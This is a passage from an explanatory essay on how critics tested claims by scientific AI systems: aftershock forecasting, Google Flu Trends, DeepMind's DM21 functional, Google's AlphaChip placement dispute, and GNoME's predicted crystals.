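He wrote to Phoebe DeVries, the first author, who did not answer, and then spent six months preparing a submission to *Nature*. In January 2019 the journal declined to correct the paper, on the grounds that its authors were mainly interested in insight into nature and not in "details of the algorithm design". DeVries and Meade were harsher in a letter quoted by Synced. They wrote that they were earthquake scientists who had set out to gain some insight into aftershocks and had done so, and that the people who wrote the comments "do not".

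*Nature*'s reason was bad. The abstract's first result was a comparison of accuracy, and anyone who reports accuracy on a test set has to answer questions about that test set. Shah's lack of training in seismology was also irrelevant to those questions. *Scientific Reports*, a journal from the same publisher, was stricter in a recent case. Its *Retraction Note* (2026) withdrew a study of earthquake prediction in Los Angeles because the researchers had split their data in a way that did not suit a time-dependent task, which inflated the results. The cases differ because nobody has shown that the Harvard and Google score depended on a bad split, but the *Scientific Reports* editors did treat the split as part of the science.

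### Google Flu Trends

The aftershock critics had everything they needed. The critics of Google Flu Trends, an earlier and more famous system, had only its published output.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects reports of how many doctor visits are for flu-like illness, but its figures typically arrive about two weeks late. In 2009 a team from Google and the CDC reported in *Nature* that Google searches could give a good estimate with a delay of about a day. On a flu season they had held back for testing, their estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

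*The Parable of Google Flu*, published in *Science* in 2014 by David Lazer and three colleagues, describes the errors of Google Flu Trends. The system missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the normal flu season, and Google revised it. From August 2011, the revised version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. Its estimates were more than 50% too high during the 2011–12 season, and in early 2013 its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's figure.

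Lazer and colleagues then built a forecast from earlier CDC reports and the usual seasonal pattern. Over the test period, its average error was about a third smaller than Google's (0.311 against 0.486). Even three-week-old CDC figures predicted current flu levels better than Google's estimates did.

Old data can give the better estimate because the flu usually changes gradually. If 3% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness two weeks ago, the figure today is unlikely to be 1% or 9%, and the time of year is a good guide to whether it is rising or falling. Google's model estimated each week's flu level from searches without using the latest CDC figures, so it could not correct its errors. Those errors were strongly correlated from one week to the next, so if one week's estimate was far too high, the next week's was probably too high as well. Any method that used the recent CDC figures would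 have detected this pattern.

Google's method of choosing search terms was another weakness. The team searched 50 million terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some will match by coincidence, and many will match only because they are also popular in winter. Google's engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball by hand, for example. The critics called the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". This helps explain why it passed its original test, since a winter detector will do well in any ordinary flu season.

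People commonly blamed the errors of 2012–13 on alarming news coverage, which may have led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues accepted that this could have contributed, but it could not explain more than two years of overestimates. They suspected Google's changes to its search engine. In June 2011 the company reported that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could increase flu-related searches even if the number of flu cases stayed the same.

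They could not confirm this, because Google had never published the 45 search terms in its model, and the few examples it had given seemed to have little to do with either the flu figures or Google's estimates. They did have a public estimate and a public official figure for each week, which let them measure the errors beyond dispute but not find their cause. Critics of Google's breast-screening system asked for this kind of data in 2020 and did not get it.

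The critics found that search data contained useful information about the flu. When they combined Google's estimates with the lagged CDC data, the average error fell to 0.232, less than half that of Google's estimates alone. The overclaim was that search data were sufficient on their own. Google revised the system again in October 2013 and stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

### DM21 and the fractional electrons

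The dispute over DeepMind's DM21 was about what counts as a new test case. DM21 is a neural network for density functional theory, the method chemists most often use to calculate the energy of molecules. Following every electron in a molecule takes too much computation, but physicists proved in the 1960s that the electron density, a map of how likely an electron is to be at each point, determines the energy. The rule that turns the density into an energy is called a density functional. Nobody knows its exact form, and researchers have proposed more than 400 approximations.

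Most standard functionals fail when atoms share electrons at a distance. If two hydrogen nuclei share a single electron and are pulled far apart, each has half an electron on average. According to quantum mechanics, the energy of an atom with half an electron lies exactly midway between its energies with none and with one. Standard functionals give a lower energy, so they spread electrons out unrealistically. In one well-known failure, they predict that a chlorine atom infinitely far from a sodium atom still keeps part of the sodium's electron.

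Kirkpatrick, Cohen and Gaunt (2021) announced in *Simulating matter on the quantum scale with AI* that DM21 had solved such problems. Voss (2023) explains in *Machine learning for accuracy in density functional approximations* that DeepMind added imaginary atoms with fractional electrons to the training data and calculated their correct energies from the straight-line rule. To show that this had worked, the team also trained DM21m without the fractional atoms. DM21 did much better than DM21m on a "bond-breaking benchmark", which tracks the energy of 11 two-atom molecules as their atoms move apart.

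In *Comment on "Pushing the frontiers of density functionals"* (*Science*, 2022), Gerasimov, Losev and six colleagues argued that the benchmark was not a fair test of this point. A two-atom molecule stretched far enough is physically the same as two separate atoms with fractional electrons, and DeepMind had trained DM21 on those atoms. They estimated that about half of the benchmark overlapped with the training data in this way. One of them, Michael Medvedev, compared the test to examining a schoolboy on a problem he had watched the teacher solve five minutes earlier, in Skoltech's *Scientists doubt that DeepMind's AI is as good for fractional-charge systems* (2022).

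An example with invented numbers shows how such an overlap can mislead. Suppose a benchmark has ten cases, five with the atoms close together and five with them far apart. Model A was trained on the separate atoms and Model B was not. Errors are in kilocalories per mole, and an error below 1 is very good.

| | Error on 5 close cases | Error on 5 stretched cases | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
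| Model A | 6 | 1 | (5 × 6 + 5 × 1) / 10 = 3.5 |
| Model B | 6 | 11 | (5 × 6 + 5 × 11) / 10 = 8.5 |
| Model A on new atoms, if it only memorised | 6 | 11 | 8.5 |
| Model A on new atoms, if it learned the rule | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |

Model A looks more than twice as accurate as Model B, but its whole advantage comes from the five cases whose answers were effectively in its training data. If it only memorised those answers, the leak has cut its average error by 5, and it is no better than Model B on new atoms. If it learned the general rule, its score reflects its real accuracy. Its average error on the benchmark is 3.5 either way, so the benchmark cannot distinguish the two explanations. A test on stretched molecules made of atoms that were not in the training data could distinguish them. The critics asked DeepMind to compare DM21 and DM21m on an independent test of this kind.

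The critics also examined the paper's other evidence. DeepMind had cited DM21's symmetrical arrangement of electrons in a compressed chain of hydrogen atoms as a point in its favour. Using the published code, the critics could not get the DM21 calculation to converge for a 24-atom chain. With DM21m they found two solutions, and the symmetrical one was less stable by 44.4 kilocalories per mole. DeepMind's calculation might therefore have stopped at the wrong solution, though a result for DM21m does not prove this about DM21. On another benchmark, DM21 outperformed DM21m on all four small systems, but its errors grew with distance and two of the systems were also in the bond-breaking set.

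DeepMind's *Response to Comment on "Pushing the frontiers of density functionals"* (2022) called the critics' points "either incorrect or not relevant" to the paper's main conclusions or to DM21's general quality. It had a good case on general quality. DM21's average error on a large benchmark of ordinary chemistry was 1.5 kilocalories per mole, compared with 3.6 for SCAN, a widely used conventional functional. The critics themselves agreed that the test set as a whole overlapped little with the training data, as did a later review, *Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025).

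But DM21m, which had no training on fractional electrons, did somewhat better than DM21 on that benchmark. The good general score therefore cannot show that DM21 learned how fractional electrons behave, although the paper's title claimed to have solved "the fractional electron problem". DeepMind had a sound scientific reason to train DM21 on the fractional atoms, since the straight-line rule is an exact law that any good functional should obey, but it then needed to test it on different atoms. The critics concluded only that DM21's ability to generalise was "yet to be determined", and they praised the idea of teaching a network exact physical laws through its training data.

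Later work has mostly tested how useful DM21 is in practice. *Deep Mind 21 functional does not extrapolate to transition metal chemistry* (2024) tried it on compounds of metals such as iron, which its training data did not cover. The calculations often failed to converge on an answer. When they did converge, DM21 was about as accurate as B3LYP, a popular older functional, and sometimes more accurate.

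In *On the practical applicability of modern DFT functionals for chemical computations* (2025), Kulaev, Ryabov and colleagues, including two of the 2022 critics, used DM21 to find the shapes of molecules. This requires the slope of the energy as each atom moves, and small bumps in the network's energies distort this slope. There was also no efficient way to calculate the slopes directly, so each adjustment of a molecule with *N* atoms took 6*N* + 1 energy calculations, or 121 for a molecule of 20 atoms. These problems make DM21 harder for chemists to use, but they do not show whether it memorised its fractional atoms.

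### What the critics could and could not settle

The aftershock dispute had the clearest outcome because the original team had released the most. Anyone who doubts Mignan and Broccardo can fit their two-parameter model to the same data and check the AUC. With DM21, outsiders could spot the overlap from DeepMind's account of its training data, but finding out what the network had learned would take new test cases or a new network trained without some of the atoms.

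The stress values in the aftershock study came from uncertain reconstructions of how each fault had moved. The study and its critics used the same list of past earthquakes, and the simple model matched the neural network on that list. Only tests on new earthquakes can show whether either model would be much use after the next large one.

Openness also exposes a team to criticism that a secretive team avoids. If the Harvard and Google researchers had published only their abstract, which reported 0.849 against 0.583, nobody could have shown that a simple formula did as well on the same cubes. Counting refuted claims is therefore a poor way to judge who overclaims most, because the count leaves out claims that nobody can re-analyse.

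## Rebuilding the system: the dispute over Google's chip-design paper

In June 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system could lay out parts of a computer chip at least as well as human engineers, and much faster. Most of the chip designs behind the result were trade secrets, so critics could not re-analyse the data as they had with the aftershock study. Instead, they rebuilt the missing parts of the system and ran it on other chip designs. The dispute has lasted more than five years and has so far involved a firing, a lawsuit and investigations by two publishers.

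### Placing blocks on a chip

A chip can have millions of standard cells, small circuits that each do one simple operation. It also has from a few to thousands of macros, much larger blocks that mostly hold memory. Macro placement means deciding where the macros go. Bad placement makes the wires between components longer, which slows the chip and wastes power, or sends more wires through one spot than can fit there.

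Nobody knows the exact length of the wires until software has routed them all, which takes hours. Engineers therefore use a quick estimate, which Markov (2024) explains in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. For each group of components that need connecting, they draw the smallest box that contains all the connection points and add its width to its height:

length ≈ (max *x* − min *x*) + (max *y* − min *y*)

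If three points lie at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 6), the estimate is 3 + 5 = 8. Moving the third point to (3, 3) cuts it to 3 + 2 = 5.

In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Their program divides the chip into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters. A neural network then places the macros on the grid one at a time, taking the earlier placements into account. After the last macro, an older technique that treats wires as springs positions the clusters, and the program scores the layout. Over many repetitions, training makes the network more likely to make the choices that led to good scores.

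The score is a proxy cost, a quick substitute for the measurements engineers make on a finished design. With the weights that Google's engineers later recommended to outsiders, it is:

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Density measures how tightly the components are packed, and congestion measures how many wires must run through the same space. All three terms are scaled to be comparable, and lower values are better.

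Google first trained the network on 20 blocks of its own AI chips, called TPUs, a stage known as pre-training, and then trained it further on each new block it had to lay out. Based on a comparison on five TPU blocks, the *Nature* paper reported that the system took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable" to those of human engineers on all key measures. It also reported that the system beat two automatic baselines, an academic program called RePlAce and simulated annealing, a method from the early 1980s.

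### The old method

Simulated annealing starts with a complete layout and changes it a little at a time, for example by swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost. It also keeps some that raise the cost, usually with probability

P = e^(−Δ/*T*)

where Δ is the increase in cost and *T* is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. At a temperature of 0.005, a change that makes the cost 0.005 worse has a 37% chance of surviving. At 0.001 the chance is below 1%. Early in the search, the method can therefore escape from a mediocre layout that no single change would improve, and later it settles down.

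Annealing can minimise the same proxy cost as Google's network, and it needs no training. But its results depend heavily on which changes it may make, where it starts and how long it runs, so a team that wants to beat it can easily use a badly tuned version as the baseline without meaning to.

### The study Google declined to publish

Some Google researchers thought this had happened. In an internal draft, *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*, they gave annealing two more kinds of move and a better starting layout. According to Markov, they tested the methods on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public IBM circuits, and annealing usually found better layouts in less time. They also ran RePlAce on whole circuits, as its designers intended, whereas the *Nature* team had run it on clusters. On one IBM circuit, Google's system used 60% more wire than RePlAce (44.1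 against 27.5), partly because the coarse grid forced small macros apart.

Google refused to publish the draft. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), a reply to critics, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean quote the company's review committee, which found that the experiments did not support the draft's conclusions. They also say they gave the committee short scripts with which the AI system beat the draft's improved annealing. Dean headed Google's research division and was a co-author of the *Nature* paper. Outsiders cannot tell who was right about the TPU blocks, because they have neither the blocks nor the scripts.

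Google fired Satrajit Chatterjee, a manager who had led much of the work on the draft, in March 2022. The draft appeared online anonymously that month. In a Reuters story carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, *Google Faces Internal Battle Over Research on AI to Speed Chip Design*, Google said that colleagues had accused him of harassing behaviour but declined to say why it had fired him. Goldie told the *New York Times* that Chatterjee had spent years spreading misinformation about her and Mirhoseini. His lawyer denied the allegations and said Chatterjee had not leaked the draft.

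Chatterjee sued Google in May 2022. His *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) alleges that Google fraudulently claimed to have revolutionised chip layout and fired him for saying so. According to Communications of the ACM (2023), the complaint also describes the results of a fair comparison as "decidedly mixed". Mixed results would be a serious criticism of the *Nature* paper, but not evidence of fraud. Goldie and colleagues cite a sworn statement in which a Google investigator, who was a witness for the company in the lawsuit, said Chatterjee had admitted to having no evidence for his suspicion.

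In July 2023 a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the whistleblower and wrongful-termination claims (Bloomberg, *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead*, 2023). The ruling did not decide whether the science was sound. Press coverage seems to stop there, with no verdict or settlement reported by late 2026.

### The first rebuild

The most thorough outside test came from Andrew Kahng, a chip-design researcher at the University of California, San Diego, who had reviewed the paper for *Nature*. He had also written the commentary that introduced it to readers, in which he said the results could seem magical to people in his field.

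Google released much of its code in January 2022 under the name Circuit Training. It supplied the proxy-cost calculation and the spring-based placement only as compiled programs, which outsiders could run but not read. It left out the annealing code and the 20 blocks it had used for pre-training. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered the hidden parts and got answers to other questions from Google's engineers. They then ran Google's network on publicly available designs and reported that human experts and annealing produced better layouts in most of their tests.

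Patrick Madden of Binghamton University used the San Diego results to add Google's method to a chart of placement programs that he had kept for over 20 years. He told Communications of the ACM, for *Updates Spark Uproar*, that Google's method needed 35% more wire than RePlAce on average across 18 chips, and that annealing needed 17% more. These figures help show the size of the differences, but they do not independently confirm the San Diego study because any mistake in it would also affect them.

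### Markov's case against the paper

Igor Markov, a specialist in chip layout and a former professor at the University of Michigan, combined the leaked draft and the San Diego study in a preprint, *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023). He ran no new experiments. ACM's magazine published a version of the preprint in 2024.

Several of his points do not depend on new experiments. Google's headline claim of six hours left out pre-training, which took 48 hours. Google reported results on only five blocks and did not say how many macros they contained or how large the macros were. The paper compared its system with annealing on the proxy cost but gave no measurements of the finished chip for annealing. It also claimed better timing (fewer signals arriving too late), although the proxy cost does not measure timing. When the San Diego team repeated its runs on one design, the standard deviation of one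 timing measure was more than half the average, so a good result on five blocks might have been luck.

Other parts of Markov's article go further than his evidence. He wrote that the paper involved several kinds of cherry-picking and "likely data contamination", another name for data leakage. He suspected leakage because Google had not released its training blocks, and because a later Google study found better layouts only after pre-training on earlier versions of the same design. These are good reasons to ask how similar the training and test blocks were, but they do not make leakage likely.

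### Google's objections and the second rebuild

Goldie and colleagues directed most of their reply at the San Diego study because it was the only published experiment against them. They argued that the San Diego team had not run the method as described in *Nature*. By then Google had renamed the method AlphaChip and released a pre-trained network, so the team could address the objections with new experiments. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues reported these experiments in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed engineering journal accepted in December 2025.

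| | *Nature* paper | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released network, and the team's own attempts |
| Graphics processors for training | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Programs collecting trial layouts | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Chip technology | 7 nanometres or smaller | 45 and 12 nanometres | 45, 12 and 7 nanometres |

Google's most important objection was that the 2023 test used a network without pre-training. Goldie and colleagues compared this to judging AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, by a version that had never seen a game. They reported that on the open-source Ariane processor, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one produced in six. The San Diego team answered in 2023 that it could not have pre-trained the network as Google had, because Google had kept the blocks it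 used private. In its own instructions, Google also described results without pre-training as "comparable or better" than those in the paper.

The new experiments show that Google was partly right. On BlackParrot, a larger processor, layouts from the pre-trained network had 16% to 31% less wire than layouts from a network trained from scratch. On the 7-nanometre version of MemPool, the largest design, training from scratch failed but the pre-trained network succeeded. The 2023 study had therefore probably underestimated Google's method on large designs. On Ariane, however, training from scratch took about as long as starting from the pre-trained network, so Cheng and colleagues did not see the large time saving that Google had reported.

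The San Diego team used about ten times as many collecting programs as before but kept to eight graphics processors. It justified this with a 2022 paper by Google researchers, who recommended an eight-processor setup and said the collecting programs affected speed rather than quality. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on Google's account of its own system, and the team did not run the full-sized version. Because the setup was smaller, the San Diego running times of 36 to 189 hours for the pre-trained network do not disprove the six-hour claim. The team estimated that its hardware was about 2.6 times slower than the hardware Google had used for its public example, and it let most runs continue for twice as long as Google suggested.

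The extra time was meant to address the third objection, that the 2023 study had stopped training too early. Goldie and colleagues had examined the four training curves that the San Diego team put online and found that none had levelled off. The team doubled the usual number of training rounds from 200 to 400 and restarted failed runs on the larger designs up to twice, but some runs still failed. One run could succeed and the next fail on the same machine, with the same design and the same starting random number. This inconsistency makes the tool harder to use and harder to test fairly, because a critic's failed run may be bad luck.

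The fourth objection was that chips made with older technology differ from modern ones. At smaller sizes, manufacturers often need several passes to print one layer of wires, so wiring gets congested sooner. The San Diego team added two kinds of 7-nanometre test. One used a free design kit made for academic research. The other used Google's only public test case, a version of Ariane in a commercial 7-nanometre technology, but its files lacked the information needed for full routing. So no test combined a real 7-nanometre manufacturing process with a fully routed chip. Cheng and colleagues list no remaining gap under this objection, which seems too generous to their own study.

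Google had also complained that the San Diego team rewrote parts of the system and might have introduced errors. In the new study, Google's own compiled program calculated all the final proxy costs. The team used its rewritten version only inside the annealing search, where a mistake would more likely have hurt annealing than helped it. The team also strengthened annealing with a technique from 1994. Eighty copies of the search run in parallel, and at nine points the best eight replace all the others.

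### What the second rebuild found

The table shows total wire length in metres after full routing; shorter is better. Ariane has 133 macros, BlackParrot 220 and MemPool 324. "Cadence" is a commercial placement tool from the chip-software company of that name. Engineers at IBM, ETH Zurich and San Diego made the human layouts.

| Design and technology | AlphaChip, from scratch | AlphaChip, pre-trained | Annealing | RePlAce | Cadence | Human |
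|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 45 nm | 4.65 | 5.00 | 3.98 | 5.13 | 4.06 | 4.68 |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 47.8 | 33.2 | 28.9 | 26.9 | 23.1 | 25.9 |
| MemPool, 45 nm | 119.6 | 112.5 | 115.2 | 113.3 | 102.9 | 107.6 |
| Ariane, 7 nm | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | 11.4 | 8.9 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| MemPool, 7 nm | Failed | 27.2 | 26.9 | 26.2 | 23.3 | 24.6 |

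The team also tested the three designs in a commercial 12-nanometre technology but could publish only relative figures. In all nine cases, Cadence's tool used 9% to 34% less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip. It was also much faster, taking 20 minutes on eight processor threads for the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, against 11 hours for annealing and 64 hours for AlphaChip on much more hardware.

Google objects to such comparisons, arguing that commercial tools improve every year and may have borrowed from its work. The San Diego team therefore tested the 7-nanometre Ariane with the 2019 version of Cadence's tool, which was available before Google first described its method in April 2020. The resulting layout used 13% less wire than AlphaChip's, though this is only one design.

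Cheng and colleagues conclude that annealing remains superior to the latest AlphaChip, but their results are closer than that suggests. Annealing used less wire in seven of the nine cases and had the lower proxy cost in six, while AlphaChip had the better total timing in a small majority. The evidence against AlphaChip is weakest on MemPool, the largest of the three designs, where AlphaChip had the lower proxy cost in all three technologies. On a chip made from four copies of Google's Ariane, with 532 macros, annealing needed an estimated 12% less wire and took 10 hours, compared with 189 for AlphaChip.

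The results on Ariane were not due to luck. The team trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the 7-nanometre version and ran annealing ten times. The worst annealing run used 8% less wire than the best AlphaChip run. The team did not do repeated runs with the pre-trained network, but a single run fell within the range of the runs trained from scratch.

There is also good evidence that the team ran Google's system properly. On Google's public version of Ariane, its pre-trained AlphaChip reached a proxy cost of 0.761, which is better than the 0.787 from Google's own published run. Annealing reached 0.750:

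| | Wirelength | Density | Congestion | Proxy cost | Estimated wire (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.092 | 0.509 | 0.829 | 0.761 | 0.94 |
| Annealing | 0.081 | 0.525 | 0.814 | 0.750 | 0.80 |
| Cadence | 0.075 | 0.743 | 0.999 | 0.946 | 0.75 |

Wirelength makes up only about an eighth of the score AlphaChip is trained on, so most of the network's reward comes from reducing crowding. Cadence's layout has the least wire and by far the worst score. Penalizing crowding would make sense if the wires then failed to fit, but on the fully routed designs, Cadence's layouts had no more errors than AlphaChip's.

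The San Diego team examined this mismatch by checking whether, among 30 AlphaChip layouts of one design, those with a lower proxy cost also made better finished chips. When two layouts were compared, the one with the lower proxy cost had less wire about 70% of the time but better total timing only about 55% of the time, which is little better than chance (the rank correlations were 0.40 and 0.09). Goldie and colleagues had criticised a similar test in the 2023 study for including only low-cost layouts. This criticism is reasonable, because differences among good layouts are small and noisy, and the proxy may still separate good layouts from terrible ones. But Google's claim was about beating expert engineers, where small differences matter.

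A repeat test did not confirm one of the critics' earlier findings. Before grouping cells into clusters, Google's program had used a rough layout of the whole circuit from a commercial tool, a step that the *Nature* paper left out. In 2023 the San Diego team found that using this layout improved some results by up to 10%, a finding Markov emphasized. When the team repeated the test with the newer version of Google's code on a 7-nanometre design, the benefit disappeared. Google's own test on one TPU block had also found almost no difference. Omitting the step made the paper harder to reproduce, but the step probably does not explain Google's results.

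Cheng and colleagues leave several questions open, including how well Google's method works on very large designs and how to pre-train it reliably. Their own attempt to pre-train a network on variants of MemPool worked with three or four variants but failed with five or more, and they do not know how much extra computing power would fix this. They left out Google's currently recommended setup, which places the small cells with a newer program called DREAMPlace, because they wanted to test the 2021 claims. As of November 2025, they knew of no published study in which outsiders had reproduced those claims.

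### What the publishers did

*Nature* put an editor's note on the paper in September 2023, warning that critics had questioned its performance claims and that the editors were investigating. At about the same time, the journal retracted Kahng's commentary. According to the retraction notice, new information about Google's methods had changed his assessment.

The investigation included a second round of peer review and ended in Google's favour. Goldie and colleagues quote an April 2024 message in which a *Nature* editor told them there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 the journal removed its note and published an addendum in which Google's team described the rough starting layout and announced the pre-trained network. Markov replied that none of the main concerns had been dealt with.

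The outcome counts against the allegations of misconduct, since *Nature*'s editors and reviewers investigated the concerns and did not retract the paper. It is weaker evidence on whether AlphaChip beats other methods. The addendum contained one new experiment, on a single TPU block. A reader commenting on Communications of the ACM's report pointed out that the block was sparsely filled, so even a careless layout might have done well. One of *Nature*'s original reviewers had asked for results on public benchmarks, but the journal published both the paper and the later addendum without them.

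Markov's article then came under investigation too. ACM has attached an expression of concern to it, announcing an inquiry into its content and "transparency of disclosure". No result is publicly known. In December 2024, ACM's editor-in-chief also invited Dean and his co-authors to submit their technical reply for peer review.

### Interests on both sides

The complaint about disclosure is serious. Goldie and colleagues report that Markov held a senior post at Synopsys, which sells chip-design software that competes with Google's free method. They also report that he co-wrote the leaked draft, which his article cites without naming him and treats as one of two separate evaluations. Readers would weigh an article differently if they knew its author was reviewing his own work. The overlap also weakens his argument that separate teams had reached the same conclusion.

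Kahng also has a stake in the dispute. He and Cheng helped create RePlAce, one of the programs Google claimed to have beaten, and he wrote a textbook with Markov. Chatterjee has a lawsuit to win. Google has a reputation and a chip business to protect, and Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive, a start-up that works on chip design with AI. Their work on AlphaChip clearly helps promote the company.

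The San Diego team's openness is a better guide to the reliability of its work than its motives are. Goldie and colleagues complained that they had asked more than ten times for the circuit files behind the 2023 study and never received them. The team has since admitted that it cannot recreate some of those files, because one of the programs that made them gives different output each time. For the 2025 study it published its code, scripts and test designs, though the 12-nanometre tests still depend on confidential technology. Other researchers, including one of the journal's reviewers, have repeated the team's annealing results. Anyone with the right software licences can check most of the wire lengths in the table.

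### Why use in real chips does not settle it

Google's strongest reply is that it builds chips with AlphaChip. According to Goldie and colleagues, Google sent 10 AlphaChip layouts to the factory for one generation of TPUs, 15 for the next and 25 for the third, called Trillium, and used seven more in its Axion processors. They also say that the chip-maker MediaTek has extended the method for its own use. Markov suggested that Google might be using an inferior tool on unimportant blocks out of loyalty to its own technology. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd because the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project, and say that its engineers took a long time to trust the layouts.

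They are probably right about that. A company is unlikely to accept worse chips for three generations to defend a research paper, and the growing numbers suggest that its engineers find AlphaChip useful. But the critics claim that other automatic methods would have done as well or better, which can also be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human layout of a block needs 100 metres of wire, AlphaChip's needs 95 and a well-run annealing program's would need 90. If Google's engineers compare only the first two, they choose AlphaChip, get a better chip and report the improvement accurately, even though the annealing program would have done better still.

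The list of chips also leaves out how many blocks each one had in total, how often engineers tried AlphaChip and rejected the result, and how much of the current system matches the one in *Nature*. Google has changed its method since 2021, so good results from the current version would not show that the published one worked as described.

In May 2020 Google compared AlphaChip with two leading commercial tools by having its engineers rank layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced them. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip beat one tool on 13 blocks and lost on four, and beat the other on 15 and lost on one, with the rest tied. The study design was good, and if the results are right, they contradict the San Diego findings on commercial tools, at least for TPU blocks. Chatterjee alleges in his lawsuit that, on the contrary, Google had got better results from commercial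 tools before it submitted the paper. Google says that software licences forbid it to publish such comparisons, so outsiders have only the two conflicting accounts.

No such licence covers annealing. Google could run a strong version of it on the five blocks from the *Nature* paper, with the same computing time as AlphaChip, and publish the wire length, power and timing of the routed chips. It could protect trade secrets by publishing only ratios, as the San Diego team did for its 12-nanometre designs. Or it could run AlphaChip several times each on BlackParrot and MemPool, with its preferred settings, and release the layouts for others to measure. Madden has said that critics like him would celebrate excellent results.

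Goldie and colleagues reply that they have already reported results on Ariane and, in a 2021 follow-up paper, on a set of public contest designs. Markov objects that those designs contain only a few macros each, which makes them a poor test of macro placement. As of 2026, Google had not published a comparison with the established methods on the larger public designs.

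## Expert inspection of claimed discoveries in materials science and biology

Google kept most of its chip layouts secret, so critics had to rebuild the system that made them. But in 2023 it put hundreds of thousands of DeepMind's predicted crystals online, where any chemist could look one up and judge it without running the model. Biologists can similarly inspect a claimed pattern in public DNA data.

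An expert who inspects a claimed discovery can ask whether it is real, whether it is new, and who found it. A discovery can pass one of these tests and fail another, though the questions are easy to confuse.

### What makes a crystal stable, new and useful

A crystal is a solid whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. Chemists call it stable if its atoms could not lower their energy by forming other compounds. They check this by comparing the crystal's energy with that of the lowest-energy mixture of known compounds containing the same atoms.

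Suppose, with invented numbers, that elements A and B have an energy of 0 in their pure forms and form one known compound, AB, with an energy of −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom. The atoms in a proposed new compound, A₃B, could instead form pure A and AB, with half the atoms in each and an average energy of −0.5 eV per atom. A₃B is stable only if its energy is lower than that. Chemists call the graph of these lowest energies the convex hull, and a structure "below the hull" has a lower energy than any known mixture of the same atoms.

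Each success makes the test harder for the next candidate. If A₃B has an energy of −0.6, then A₂B at −0.70 is still more stable than the old mixture of A and AB (−0.67) but less stable than a mixture of A₃B and AB (−0.73). DeepMind could announce 2.2 million structures below the existing hull but list only 384,870 as stable because most of the 2.2 million were less stable than other new predictions or mixtures containing them.

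The energies come from density functional theory, the method that DM21 was meant to improve, and they usually describe a crystal at absolute zero. Chemists make most inorganic compounds in hot furnaces. At a temperature *T*, what counts is the free energy:

F = E − *T*S

Here S is the entropy, which is larger when the atoms can be arranged in more ways. If two metals in equal amounts can share the same positions at random, S is about 0.00006 eV per kelvin for each position. Suppose that keeping the metals in separate positions lowers the energy by 0.02 eV per position. The ordered crystal is then more stable at absolute zero, but at 1,300 kelvin (about 1,000 °C) entropy favors mixing by 0.08 eV per position, which makes the disordered crystal more stable. A calculation that ignores entropy will therefore predict ordered crystals that are unlikely to form in a furnace.

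Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, proposed that to count as a discovery, a predicted compound should be not only stable but also credible (someone could actually make it) and novel (more than a trivial extension of a known compound), and should show some evidence of being useful. They noted that chemists customarily call a compound a "material" only once it has some use.

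### DeepMind's 2.2 million structures

DeepMind's GNoME system proposed candidate materials by swapping elements in known crystals and by random search. Neural networks estimated the candidates' energies, density functional theory calculations checked the promising ones, and the results became training data for the next round. In *Nature* in November 2023, the team described the result as "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

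The system also seemed to generalise. The team's leader, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, said in Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023) that it found stable crystals with five and six elements, although its original training crystals had at most four. Keith Butler, a materials chemist at University College London who was not involved, thought this mattered because discovery means looking in unexplored places.

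Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri have spent decades making new compounds by hand. They read the first 250 of the 2,047 entries that DeepMind had published in more detail, looking for obvious problems. They also compared the symmetry of all 384,870 crystals on the stable list with that of known crystals, and closely studied ten entries chosen at random from the list.

Some of the entries the chemists read looked chemically implausible. One, TbSmF₃₀, has 30 fluorine atoms for every two metal atoms, and many of these are paired as molecules of fluorine gas inside the solid. The chemists knew of no fluoride like it and suspected an error in how the calculations treat gases.

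A much more common problem was the ordering of similar metals. The lanthanides, a family of 15 metals that includes terbium, holmium and erbium, are so alike that in a real crystal they nearly always share positions at random. DeepMind's calculations gave each metal its own positions, which made one known kind of crystal appear to be many new ones. For example, the entry Tb₁₆HoEr₃Ir₁₂ has 20 lanthanide atoms for every 12 of iridium, a ratio of 5 to 3. If the three lanthanides share positions, the entry matches Tb₅Ir₃, a long-known compound with the same ratio and a repeating unit of almost exactly the same size.

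| Entry in DeepMind's data | Known relative | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Tb₁₆HoEr₃Ir₁₂ | Tb₅Ir₃ | Three similar metals in separate positions |
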